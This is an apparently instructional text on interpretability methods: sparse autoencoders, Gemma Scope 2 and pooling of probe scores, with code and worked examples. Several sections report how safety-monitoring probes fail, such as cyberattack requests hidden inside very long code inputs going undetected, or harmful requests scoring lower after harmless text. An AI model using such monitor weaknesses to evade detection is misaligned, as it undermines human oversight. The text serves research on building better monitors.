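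"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" compares JumpReLU and TopK SAEs with 131k features, trained on activations from Gemma 2 9B. At equal sparsity, the JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as the TopK SAEs or slightly better. Five human raters judged 405 features and found JumpReLU and TopK features about equally interpretable.

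Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on two smaller models, and BatchTopK gave better reconstructions on both. On Gemma 2 2B, though, it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the lowest of three settings for k. Neither method is clearly better across these tests, so a result probably depends more on the SAE's width and sparsity than on which of the two methods was used.

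### Matryoshka training

All of these methods favor descriptions with few active features, which can distort the features. Suppose a model represents a comma as the sum of a "punctuation" direction and a "comma" direction. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct it. If the comma feature's decoder vector is instead the sum of both directions, that feature alone gives the same reconstruction. The punctuation feature can then stay off on commas, even though a comma is punctuation. Researchers call this feature absorption.

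In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) address this problem by changing the loss. They number the features and require each of several nested groups to rebuild x on its own, such as the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and then the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the groups. If the smallest group contains the punctuation feature but not the comma feature, the punctuation feature has to be active on commas too for that group to rebuild x well.

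On artificial data with known parent and child concepts, an ordinary SAE switched the parent feature off whenever a child was active, while the Matryoshka SAE kept it on. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that separate training runs of Matryoshka SAEs may still produce different features.

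Matryoshka training also gives the feature numbers some meaning. In an ordinary SAE, feature 12 is no more important than feature 60,000. McDougall and colleagues used a Matryoshka loss for Gemma Scope 2, and its low-numbered features tend to be active more often.

### Encoder and decoder directions

Each SAE feature has two directions. The encoder direction determines how strongly an input activates the feature, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. They were identical in the worked example, but most SAEs learn them separately.

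A feature's encoder and decoder directions might differ because decoder directions can overlap. Suppose feature A has the decoder direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 0) contains only A, but its dot product with B's decoder direction is 1.8. If B's encoder direction is (0, 1.25) instead, its dot product is 0 with (3, 0) and 1 with B's decoder direction, so the encoder can detect B without interference from A. The cosine between B's encoder and decoder directions is 0.8.

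With more features than dimensions, no choice of encoder directions can remove all the interference, so the SAE still needs biases or thresholds.

Researchers steer a model by adding a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, because that direction describes what the feature contributes to the stream. A trained probe's direction is more like an encoder direction, since both are used for detection. So a low cosine between a complaint probe and a feature's decoder direction doesn't show that the probe and the feature detect different things.

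### Width and L0

An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number active on a token. Dividing L0 by width gives the average share of tokens on which a feature is active. With an L0 of 50, a feature is active on average on one token in 328 for a 16k dictionary, one in 1,311 for 64k and one in 5,243 for 256k. Features in wider dictionaries therefore tend to be more specific, unless L0 rises in proportion.

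An SAE can have fewer usable features than its stated width. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of features stopped activating during training without countermeasures. They reduced this by initializing each encoder direction to equal its decoder direction and by adding a loss that trained inactive features to predict what the active ones had missed. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations, 7% of features were still dead, meaning they had not activated in 10 million tokens.

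Some features are active on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more of these features in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in another design, and the features tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of all features, but 70 of them would add at least 7 active features to the average token.

A lower L0 means fewer active features per token, but it can make the features wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it recovered the true features exactly. At 5, every feature mixed in parts of others that tended to occur with it. At 18, some features were mixed but many were still correct. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, or whether a single true value exists, so a finding is more convincing if it holds at several L0 settings.

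### Measuring fidelity

The most common measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

```
FVU = average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − mean‖²
explained variance = 1 − FVU
```

The denominator is the error from always predicting the mean vector. If that error averages 4, and three SAEs have average errors matching those in the worked example, the SAEs' explained variances are 91%, 88% and 69%.

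The first token's enormous activations can dominate both averages and distort this measure. McDougall and colleagues leave out special tokens such as the start token. An SAE with high explained variance can also lose what the model uses, because a small share of the variance can have most of the effect, as in the Jacobian lens experiments.

Researchers test the reconstruction more directly by replacing x with x̂ during a run, letting the remaining blocks continue, and measuring how much the model's loss on the next token rises. This rise is the delta LM loss. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a rise of 0.1 means that this probability fell by about 10% on a typical token.

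Many papers instead report the share of loss "recovered", which compares the SAE with a much worse baseline, replacing the activations with zeros. It is the fraction of the resulting increase in loss that the SAE avoids. If the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the SAE is 2.18, the SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss. The figure is this high mainly because zeroing the stream raises the loss so much.

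Gao and colleagues obtained the same 98.2% for their 16-million-feature SAE. But when they spliced it into GPT-4, the loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The 10% figure is a much better measure of how much the SAE missed.

Delta LM loss isn't comparable between sites either. McDougall and colleagues found it consistently higher for residual stream SAEs than for attention and MLP SAEs, although FVU was about the same. This is probably because splicing in a residual stream SAE replaces everything the earlier blocks wrote, while the other SAEs replace only one sublayer's contribution.

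Lower reconstruction error doesn't always make an SAE more useful. With an unlimited dictionary, an SAE could store a separate direction for every possible activation vector and rebuild each one from a single feature. Gao and colleagues point out that such an SAE would have perfect sparsity and no reconstruction error, but would reveal no structure in the activations.

### Writing an edit back into the model

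Researchers can change a feature's activation and continue the run to see how the output changes. There are two ways to write the edited features back:

```
replace:        x_new = W_dec f_new + b_dec
add the edit:   x_new = x + W_dec (f_new − f)
```

Replacing x discards everything the SAE failed to rebuild. Adding only the edit keeps this reconstruction error in the stream.

In the worked example, TopK gave the activations (2.5, 0.5, 0), so the reconstruction of x = (3, 1) was (2.5, 0.5) and the error was (0.5, 0.5). If a researcher sets the second feature to zero, the reconstruction becomes (2.5, 0). The researcher can replace x with that vector, or add the change in the reconstruction, (0, −0.5), to x, which gives (3, 0.5). With no edit, replacing x with its reconstruction still changes it to (2.5, 0.5), but the second method leaves x unchanged.

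If a study replaces the activation vector with an edited SAE reconstruction, its results should be compared with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction. Comparing them with the original model would mix the effect of editing the feature with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

Adding the edit avoids that damage but can fail to remove all of the concept. The edited vector (3, 0.5) still has a component of 0.5 along the second feature's direction, because the feature's activation was only half of the true value. If removing a feature has no effect, the model's output may not depend on the concept, or the reconstruction error may still contain enough of the concept to keep the output the same.

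*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used the second method. The researchers found SAE features whose average activation was higher in more story-like texts, and subtracted those features' decoder contributions from the original activations. They left the first position unchanged because its activations are outliers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 1,211 such features across all layers lowered the "agency" of generated texts (how much they centred on characters who act) by 1.53 points on a five-point scale. Removing the same number of random features lowered it by 0.06. Since both edits kept the reconstruction error, imperfect reconstruction can't explain the difference. But random features may be active less often, so removing them may change the vectors less.

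### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It includes SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the 4B model, McDougall and colleagues list these options:

| Layers | Sites | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| 9, 17, 22, 29 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
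| 9, 17, 22, 29 | Residual stream only | 1m | 10, 50, 150 |

All of them use JumpReLU. The developers replaced the usual penalty on L0 with one that grows as L0 moves away from a target, which solves JumpReLU's unpredictable sparsity. Another penalty eliminated features that were active on more than 10% of tokens.

The release also contains transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder uses a sparse set of features to predict an MLP's output from its input. A crosscoder learns a single set of features across several sites, which in this release are the residual stream at the four selected layers.

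File names give L0 only as a range, with "small" meaning 10–20 and "medium" meaning 30–60. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls the highest range "big" and lists it as 90–150, while the download page calls it "large" and lists it as 60–150. The `config.json` file saved with each SAE gives the exact L0. The width labels 256k and 262k refer to the same dictionary of 262,144 features.

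Google DeepMind recommends the residual stream SAEs at the selected layers, with a width of 262k and a medium L0, for finding features related to a behaviour. On the download page, McDougall and colleagues recommend a width of either 64k or 256k, also with a medium L0. A medium L0 isn't available for most layers, because the set that covers every layer only has targets of 10 and 100. The L0 should also be reported with the invented complaint result to identify the SAE, since layer 17 has several with a width of 64k.

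The developers trained the SAEs for the pretrained models on text similar to Gemma 3's own pretraining data. For the chat models, they trained those SAEs further on conversations. The user prompts came from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models wrote the replies.

Feature 812 in a chat SAE started out as feature 812 in the matching pretrained SAE, but it may have changed since, so a researcher should check the pretrained feature's description before reusing it. Customer emails outside a chat may also differ from the conversations used to train the chat SAEs, which is a reason to measure how well the SAEs reconstruct activations from those emails.

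### Checking that an SAE matches the model and site

The sample code on the download page uses a path to layer 12 in the folder for the four selected layers, which doesn't contain it. Layer 12 is in the folder `resid_post_all`, which covers every layer.

An SAE that loads without an error may still not match the activations. Checking the input length isn't enough, since activations at many sites have the same length of 2,560. Running the SAE on several neighbouring layers is a better test. The code below assumes that `hidden_states` comes from running a text of at least several hundred tokens through the chat version of Gemma 3 4B.

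```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae, cfg, _ = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post",
    sae_id="layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium")

def check(x):
    f = sae.encode(x)
    error = (x - sae.decode(f)).pow(2).sum()
    spread = (x - x.mean(0)).pow(2).sum()
    l0 = (f > 0).sum(-1).float().mean()
    return l0.item(), (1 - error / spread).item()

for i in range(16, 21):
    x = hidden_states[i][0, 1:].float()   # leave out the start token
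    print(i, check(x))
```

Each printed line shows the entry's number, the measured L0 and the explained variance. The explained variance should be highest at entry 18, which holds layer 17's resid_post, and the L0 there should be close to the value in `config.json`. If entry 17 or 19 gives better results, the layer numbering is probably off by one. If the results are poor at every entry, the activations may come from another site or have the wrong scale.

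Scale often causes problems with other SAEs. Gao and colleagues, for instance, subtract the average of each vector's entries and rescale the vector to length 1 before encoding it, so any vector passed to their SAEs needs the same preparation. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs don't need this step because their developers built the rescaling into the weights after training.

The test may not reveal a mix-up between the pretrained and chat versions. The chat SAEs began as copies of the pretrained ones, so either set might rebuild the other model's activations fairly well. To rule out a mix-up, the researcher has to compare the names, where `it` marks the instruction-tuned chat version and `pt` marks the pretrained one.

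## Pooling activations and probe scores over tokens

A probe gives every token its own score, but a label such as "complaint" usually applies to a whole email. Pooling combines the values from many tokens into one value or vector for the text. The four-email example used only the vector at each email's last token, which is one form of pooling, but other forms can rank the same emails differently.

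### Six pooling rules

Suppose a text has n tokens with activation vectors x_1 to x_n, and a linear probe with direction w gives token t the score s_t = w · x_t. McKenzie and colleagues compared six probes that turn a text into one score in different ways:

```
mean:                  (s_1 + ... + s_n) / n
maximum:               max over t of s_t
last token:            s_n
max of rolling means:  max over i of (s_i + ... + s_(i+T−1)) / T
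softmax:               sum over t of a_t s_t,         a_t = softmax over t of s_t / φ
attention:             sum over t of a_t (v · x_t),   a_t = softmax over t of q · x_t
```

The max of rolling means averages the scores over every run of T consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The softmax probe takes a weighted average of the scores, in which higher-scoring tokens get more weight. This weighted average is close to the maximum score when φ is very small and close to the mean when φ is very large.

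We can compare these rules on two texts of five tokens each. Text A has the scores 0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.1 and 0.1, like an email with one furious word. Text B has the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, like an email with a mildly dissatisfied tone throughout.

| Rule | A | B | Ranked first | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.86 | B | How strongly does the average token express the concept? |
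| Maximum | 3.0 | 0.9 | A | Does any single token express it strongly? |
| Last token | 0.1 | 0.9 | B | Does the model's state at the end of the text express it? |
| Max of rolling means, T = 2 | 1.6 | 0.85 | A | Does any passage of T tokens express it strongly? |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | 2.47 | 0.86 | A | How strongly do the highest-scoring tokens express it? |

Whether the maximum or the mean ranks texts better depends on what the label means. The maximum fits better if annotators mark an email as a complaint whenever any part of it contains one, while the mean fits better if they grade how dissatisfied the writer sounds across the whole email.

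The ranking also depends on the window length T. With T = 3, the max of rolling means still ranks A first, by 1.10 to 0.87. With T = 4, both texts score 0.85. With T = 5, the window covers the whole text, so the score equals the mean and B ranks first.

The attention probe learns a direction q that determines each token's weight and a direction v that determines its contribution. Suppose the numbers in text A are the contributions v · x_t. If the third token gets a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, A scores 1.85. If the third token gets 0.04 and the others 0.24 each, A scores only 0.24. The training labels therefore determine what the probe measures.

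The two directions can also conflict. McKenzie and colleagues show a request in which "jammer" made the largest contribution but "research" and "purposes" got the most weight, and the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

### Averaging vectors or scores

Researchers can score each token and then pool the scores, or pool the vectors and then score the result. For a linear probe and the mean, the order makes no difference:

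```
w · (x_1 + ... + x_n) / n  =  (w · x_1 + ... + w · x_n) / n
```

A researcher who is sure they only need the mean can therefore save one averaged vector per email. For a 200-token email in Gemma 3 4B, that is 2,560 numbers instead of 512,000. But the average isn't enough to compute the maximum or the last-token score, so trying another rule later would mean running the model again.

The two orders give the same result only for a fixed w. Training a probe on averaged vectors can produce a different w from training it on individual tokens, each given the email's label.

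Pooling activations and pooling scores also give different results when a nonlinear step comes between scoring and pooling. Suppose two tokens score 6 and −2. Their mean is 2, which logistic regression turns into a probability of 0.88. Turning each score into a probability first gives 0.998 and 0.119, which average 0.56. The results can also differ if the probe has a hidden layer or if each vector is rescaled to length 1 before averaging.

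### Two kinds of maximum

With the maximum, it matters whether you pool or score first, even if the probe is linear. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and the probe has the direction (1, 1). Each token scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the maximum of the scores is 2. The coordinate-wise maximum takes the larger value in each position, which gives (3, 3), a vector that neither token has and that scores 6.

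The coordinate-wise maximum also depends on which coordinates the model uses. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one of them points along (1, 1), the same two tokens become (1.41, 2.83) and (1.41, −2.83). The coordinate-wise maximum is now (1.41, 2.83), which is the first token. Its score along the probe's direction is 2, not 6, even though the tokens and the probe haven't changed. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so taking the maximum of its raw coordinates is hard to justify in principle, although it sometimes works.

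Papers use "max pooling" for two different operations. McKenzie and colleagues take the maximum of the token scores. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, take a separate maximum for each coordinate, so the values for different coordinates can come from different tokens.

### Token masks

Before pooling, researchers choose which tokens to include and record the choice in a mask, which is 1 for included tokens and 0 for the rest. The masked mean is the sum of the included tokens' scores divided by the number of included tokens.

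The simplest reason to use a mask is to exclude padding. Software adds meaningless padding tokens to the shorter texts in a batch so that all the texts have the same length. Suppose text B shares a batch with a ten-token text and gets five padding tokens, each with a score of 0. Without a mask, B's mean falls from 0.86 to 0.43, below A's 0.70. If the padding comes after the text, B's last-token score also becomes 0.

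For the maximum, the code has to set masked scores to minus infinity instead of 0, because a 0 would exceed the real scores if they were −2 and −1. The function below applies the three simplest rules to an array of token scores and works whether the padding comes before or after the text.

```python
import torch

def pool(scores, mask):        # both [batch, position]; mask is True/False
    mean = scores.masked_fill(~mask, 0).sum(1) / mask.sum(1)
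    top = scores.masked_fill(~mask, float("-inf")).amax(1)
    position = torch.arange(scores.shape[1])
    end = (position * mask).amax(1)
    last = scores[torch.arange(len(scores)), end]
    return mean, top, last
```

A quick test is to score an email alone and then again in a batch with longer emails. The two scores should match apart from rounding. For rolling means, a text with fewer than T tokens has no complete window. One option is to use the ordinary mean for such texts.

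The first token needs to be masked out of pooling because its activations are outliers. When every text opens with the same start token, causal masking gives that token the same score c every time. Averaging over n tokens adds c/n to the result, so the token's effect depends on the length of the text. If c is 200, it adds 10 to the score of a 20-token email but only 1 to that of a 200-token email. With max pooling, if c is higher than every other score, all emails get the same result and the AUROC is 0.5.

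### Chat templates, prompts and responses

Chat models wrap each message in template tokens, such as markers that open and close the user's turn. These tokens appear in every conversation, so they can dilute a mean or produce a misleading maximum. They also make "last token" ambiguous, since it could mean the last word of the email, the marker that closes the user's turn, or the final token before the model starts its reply.

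These positions suit different questions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, gave six models multiple-choice questions and read the vector just before the answer. Probes on that vector predicted the model's choice with AUROCs of 99.5–100%, which is unsurprising because the model is about to write its choice. The same position may work poorly for measuring the tone of an email earlier in the prompt.

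Researchers usually pool over the response alone when the label describes the response. Bakker and Louizos averaged over a completion's tokens, leaving out the prompt, to predict whether the completion was unsafe. Sadeghi and Becker pooled over only the answer to measure truthfulness but over the whole review to measure sentiment, excluding special tokens in both cases.

Masking the prompt doesn't remove its influence, because attention can carry information from the prompt into the response vectors. This is how Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes could separate identical replies.

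A monitor that runs while the model is still writing can pool only over the tokens written so far. Bakker and Louizos averaged over the first 128 tokens of solutions to maths problems to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Their ordinary linear probes reached an AUROC of 77.9%. They chose 128 tokens partly because more than 92% of their training and validation solutions were still unfinished at that point.

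### Labels that depend on the whole text

McKenzie and colleagues trained all six of their probes on the same synthetic conversations, three times each with different random seeds. They used 40-token windows for the rolling means and φ = 5 for the softmax. On the six outside datasets, the attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with small differences between them. The last-token probe consistently did poorly. The maximum and max-of-rolling-means probes came close to the best probes on one medical dataset, MTS.

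Their explanation is that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and only the mean, softmax and attention probes use every token's vector. In the MTS data, by contrast, a few specific words may be enough to determine the label.

This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why the last token did badly, because that token's vector can contain information from the entire conversation. The result shows that a linear probe trained on synthetic data didn't recover enough of that information from one layer. Another layer might have worked better for the last-token probe.

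The ranking of the best three probes is also uncertain. The attention probe had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but the softmax probe scored slightly higher on the test data.

Even the attention probe made errors that are likely with a weighted average. It flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". Harmful requests also got lower scores when they followed harmless text, such as a request to plan a three-day trip to Barcelona.

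### Long inputs

Adding low-scoring tokens to a text lowers the mean but doesn't change the maximum. Suppose 20 tokens of an email score 5 and all the others score 0. The mean is 1 if the email has 100 tokens, but 0.05 if those 20 tokens are part of a 2,000-token thread. The maximum is 5 in both cases.

But taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If each ordinary token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, a 200-token email has an 18% chance of a false alarm and a 2,000-token email has an 86% chance. Real tokens are not independent, so the increase would probably be smaller.

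Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on very long inputs made by adding whole code repositories to a request. The ordinary long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

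They added two pooling rules of their own. MultiMax learns several directions, takes the highest token score along each, and adds these maxima. Rolling attention computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. One older method in the comparison trains a mean probe but scores new inputs by the peak of a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token.

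| Rule in training | Rule in testing | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Mean | Peak of moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long inputs | Attention | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
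| Attention | MultiMax | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention | MultiMax | 8.1% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The mean probe missed nearly every attack in the long inputs, as expected when a short request is averaged with 900,000 tokens of code. The attention probe can give the attack more weight, but it also failed. Its weights have to add up to 1 over the whole input, so the attack's share shrinks as the input gets longer. If an attack has 50 tokens, each with 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, it gets 84% of the total weight in a 1,000-token input but only about 0.6% in a 900,000-token input.

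The table shows that the attention probe missed attacks on long inputs and raised no false alarms, although Kramár and colleagues at one point describe its problem on these inputs as overtriggering.

MultiMax avoids the dilution but raises more false alarms, probably because it takes the highest of many scores. The researchers had set every threshold on short inputs, where the highest score tends to be lower. Rolling attention balanced missed attacks and false alarms better, since ordinary tokens can dilute the attack's score only within a small window.

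The attention probe trained on long inputs also worked well on them, so attention pooling can handle long inputs. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Both probes trained with the mean are linear, while the others first pass each vector through a small nonlinear network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling rule. The researchers trained each probe with 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data. They found that rolling attention reliably beat the older methods, but they couldn't tell whether it was better than their other top probes.

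### Maximum after learned features

Fujikawa and Sato studied hallucinations, meaning factual errors in a model's answers. Three models with 8 to 70 billion weights answered questions from four collections, for twelve combinations of model and collection. GPT-5 mini compared each answer with a reference and labelled it factual or hallucinated. The answers were short, averaging 6–35 tokens.

Their detector first turns each token's vector into 256 learned features. It then takes the maximum of each feature over the answer and applies a linear classifier to the 256 results. For comparison, they pooled the raw vectors first and put the result through the same kind of network. They tested the mean in both positions too. Averaging their twelve results gives:

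| Order of operations | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the raw vectors, then compute features | 0.870 | 0.862 |
| Compute features for each token, then pool | 0.869 | 0.888 |

Max pooling scored lower than mean pooling in nine of the twelve combinations when applied to raw vectors, but higher in all twelve when applied to learned features. Computing the features before pooling rather than after changed the score for mean pooling by at most 0.002 in any combination, but raised the score for max pooling by 0.007 to 0.057.

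Fujikawa and Sato suggest that pooling raw vectors destroys relationships between the entries of a single token's vector before the network can use them. For example, (3, −1) and (−1, 3) pool to (3, 3), which no longer shows that each token had one high entry and one low entry. Training can also shape a learned feature so that a high value on any one token is evidence of an error, whereas the raw coordinates are not trained for this detector.

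They also argue mathematically that taking the maximum helps training when only a few tokens are informative. If a feature is active on 5 of 100 tokens and exactly zero on the others, averaging dilutes the training signal from those 5 tokens. The argument assumes this clean split, which is rare in real features, and it doesn't prove that the maximum gives a better detector.

The researchers then asked for long answers, with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

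| Model | Last token | Mean | Maximum of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.748 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

On short answers, the last-token probe had been much closer to the maximum, and it was slightly ahead in one of the twelve combinations. In a long answer, an error can occur farther from the end. However, the long-answer experiment also used different prompts and had a different share of errors, so length may not explain the whole change. The Mistral and 70B detectors were trained on only 69 and 35 hallucinated answers, respectively.

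McKenzie and colleagues' mean probe usually beat their maximum probe, which appears to contradict Fujikawa and Sato's result. But McKenzie and colleagues' maximum picks one token by its score along a single direction, while Fujikawa and Sato's can combine 256 features from different parts of the answer. The labels also differ, since one wrong date can make an answer false but a conversation is rarely high-stakes because of a single alarming word.

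### Training and testing with the same rule

Sadeghi and Becker computed their truthfulness and sentiment directions from last-token vectors. They got held-out AUROCs of 0.957–0.983 when they also scored the last token. Applying the same directions to every token and keeping the highest score lowered the AUROC in all six combinations of model and concept, by 0.043 to 0.101.

A direction that works on the last token may work poorly elsewhere, because vectors in the middle of a text have a different mean and spread. Truthfulness probes have another problem. Causal masking makes every vector before the final word identical in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra", so if one of those shared tokens scores highest, both statements get the same maximum.

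These results often matter to people who reuse a last-token direction, but they don't show that the maximum is a bad rule. Sadeghi and Becker never computed a direction from all the tokens. They tried scoring with the maximum along directions computed from averaged vectors, but this never beat scoring with the last token.

For the mean, they recomputed the direction from averaged vectors, so training and testing both used averaged vectors. The mean's results were much closer to the last token's, at 0.007 to 0.016 worse for truthfulness and 0.006 to 0.015 better for sentiment, although the sentiment gains weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A review expresses its sentiment throughout, which may be why averaging doesn't hurt sentiment results.

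Researchers can deliberately change the pooling rule after training. In the Gemini results, switching a mean probe to the peak of a moving average cut the share of long attacks it missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. But false alarms rose to 13.6% on long ordinary inputs and 75% on harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Switching an attention probe to MultiMax caused false alarms on 44% of long ordinary inputs, while the same switch in a rolling attention probe caused them on only 1.9%.

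So a changed pooling rule needs its own test, on texts as long as those the probe will be used on, and its own threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, for example, the maximum would flag text A but the mean would not.

### Learned weights and small datasets

An attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as what to measure in them, so it may need more training data than a mean probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean probe performed best with few training examples, but the attention and softmax probes overtook it when there were more.

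Bakker and Louizos report a clearer failure of attention pooling. They wanted a probe that would work on several models without retraining, so they described each token by its angles to 600 reference texts. These angles are comparable between models even when the original vectors aren't. They predicted whether a completion was unsafe, using 600 training prompts per dataset.

On these angles, attention pooling did consistently worse than mean pooling. Unsafe completions were rare, so the probe had few examples from which to learn which tokens to weight. Giving the rare class more weight in training helped the attention probe considerably, but it still did worse than mean pooling overall. On one of the two datasets, it came close to mean pooling on short completions but did worse on longer ones.

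The attention and mean probes performed about equally well on ordinary activations, so the failure concerns attention pooling combined with angle features. Bakker and Louizos don't know the cause, but mention the amount of data and the training settings as possibilities. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes do very well on public datasets whose training and test texts come from the same source.

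### Choosing a rule

Researchers can compare pooling rules on validation data, as they do with layers, but here too the top score may be partly luck. Six rules at 34 layers give 204 combinations, even without varying T or φ.

Hazenoot and colleagues tried three pooling rules (the last token, the mean and the maximum) for their probes on single sentences from company reports and news. The most accurate environmental probe used the last token, while the most accurate social and governance probes used the maximum. But when each of the four models they tested used the rule that had done best on validation data, the models' accuracies were within a percentage point of one another on every topic. Differences that small are weak evidence that any one rule is better.

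Validation also helps only if the labels match the question being asked. Hazenoot and colleagues had only yes-or-no labels, which aren't enough to test how well a score measures the amount of a concept. So they built artificial paragraphs with a known number of sentences about the concept. Their mean-pooled probe score tracked that number more closely than the score from an alternative method based on concept directions.

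## Pooling sparse autoencoder features over a text

With a linear probe, researchers get the same result whether they score each token and average the scores or average the token vectors and score the average. With SAE features, the order matters because the encoder is nonlinear. SAE features are so sparse that most of them are zero throughout a 200-token email.

### Encoding before or after averaging

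Let f be the SAE's encoder and x_1 to x_n the activation vectors of a text's tokens. The two orders are:

```
encode first:   mean of f(x_1), ..., f(x_n)
average first:  f(mean of x_1, ..., x_n)
```

Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.5, and its pre-activations on a four-token text are 0, 0, 4 and 0. If we encode each token before pooling, these values stay the same, so the feature's mean is 1 and its maximum is 4. If we average the vectors first, the feature's pre-activation on the average vector is 1, because a pre-activation is a dot product plus a constant. That is below the threshold, so the feature's value is 0, as if the concept never appeared. In a 200-token email with a single 4 and zeros elsewhere, the average pre-activation would be 0.02.

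Averaging first can also activate a feature that wasn't active on any token. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps one feature per input, and two tokens have the pre-activations (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3). The SAE keeps the first feature on one token and the third on the other. The average is (1.5, 2, 1.5), so averaging first keeps the second feature, which was active on neither token. This can't happen with a fixed threshold, since a feature's average pre-activation can exceed the threshold only if its pre-activation on at least one token does.

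An SAE trained on single-token activations may also reconstruct averaged activations poorly, because they differ from the activations it was trained on. Averaging partly cancels what is specific to each token and keeps what the tokens share. For an ordinary SAE, it is therefore safer to encode each token first and then pool the features.

Encoding each token before pooling makes the pooled result much less sparse. In a 64k-wide SAE with an L0 of 50, a 200-token email has about 10,000 feature activations. If all 65,536 features were equally rare and independent, about 9,300 different ones would activate in the email. The real number is lower because some features are active on many tokens, but it can still be far too many to inspect by hand.

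### What each summary measures

Once each token has its feature activations, four summaries are common. The code assumes that `x` holds the vectors of one text without the start token:

```python
f = sae.encode(x)                        # [position, feature]
maximum = f.amax(0)
mean    = f.mean(0)
share   = (f > 0).float().mean(0)        # share of tokens active
total   = f.sum(0)
```

Here they are for one feature on three texts:

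| Text | Activations | Maximum | Mean | Share active | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 on one of 10 tokens | 20 | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| B | 2 on all 10 tokens | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20 |
| C | 2 on all 20 tokens | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40 |

As with probe scores, the maximum shows whether the feature activated strongly anywhere in the text, and the mean shows its average activation per token. The share shows what fraction of the tokens the feature was active on, and the sum shows its total activation. Text C has twice the sum of text B only because it is twice as long.

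The mean is the same for all three texts, so it can't distinguish one spike from a steady low level. It equals the share of active tokens multiplied by the average activation on those tokens, which is 10% × 20 for A and 100% × 2 for B. Reporting these two numbers separately removes the ambiguity.

### The effect of text length

As with the maximum of probe scores, a longer text gives a feature more chances to be active by accident. Suppose a feature is unrelated to complaints and is active at random on 0.1% of tokens. If tokens are independent, it is active at least once in about 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts.

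If every complaint has 1,000 tokens and all other emails have 100, this useless feature separates them fairly well. Scoring each email 1 if the feature appears and 0 if it doesn't gives an AUROC of 0.77.

Real activations often come in clusters, which weakens the effect. If the feature is still active on 0.1% of tokens but always in runs of ten, a run starts at only one token in 10,000, and the chance that a 1,000-token text contains a run falls to about 10%.

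Dividing by length only partly solves this problem. The expected share of active tokens is 0.1% for both groups, but only about 10% of the short emails have a share above 0, compared with 63% of the long ones. Those few short emails have shares of at least 1%, which makes the two averages equal. AUROC depends only on how the emails rank, not on how far apart their shares are, so dividing by length lowers it only from 0.77 to 0.74.

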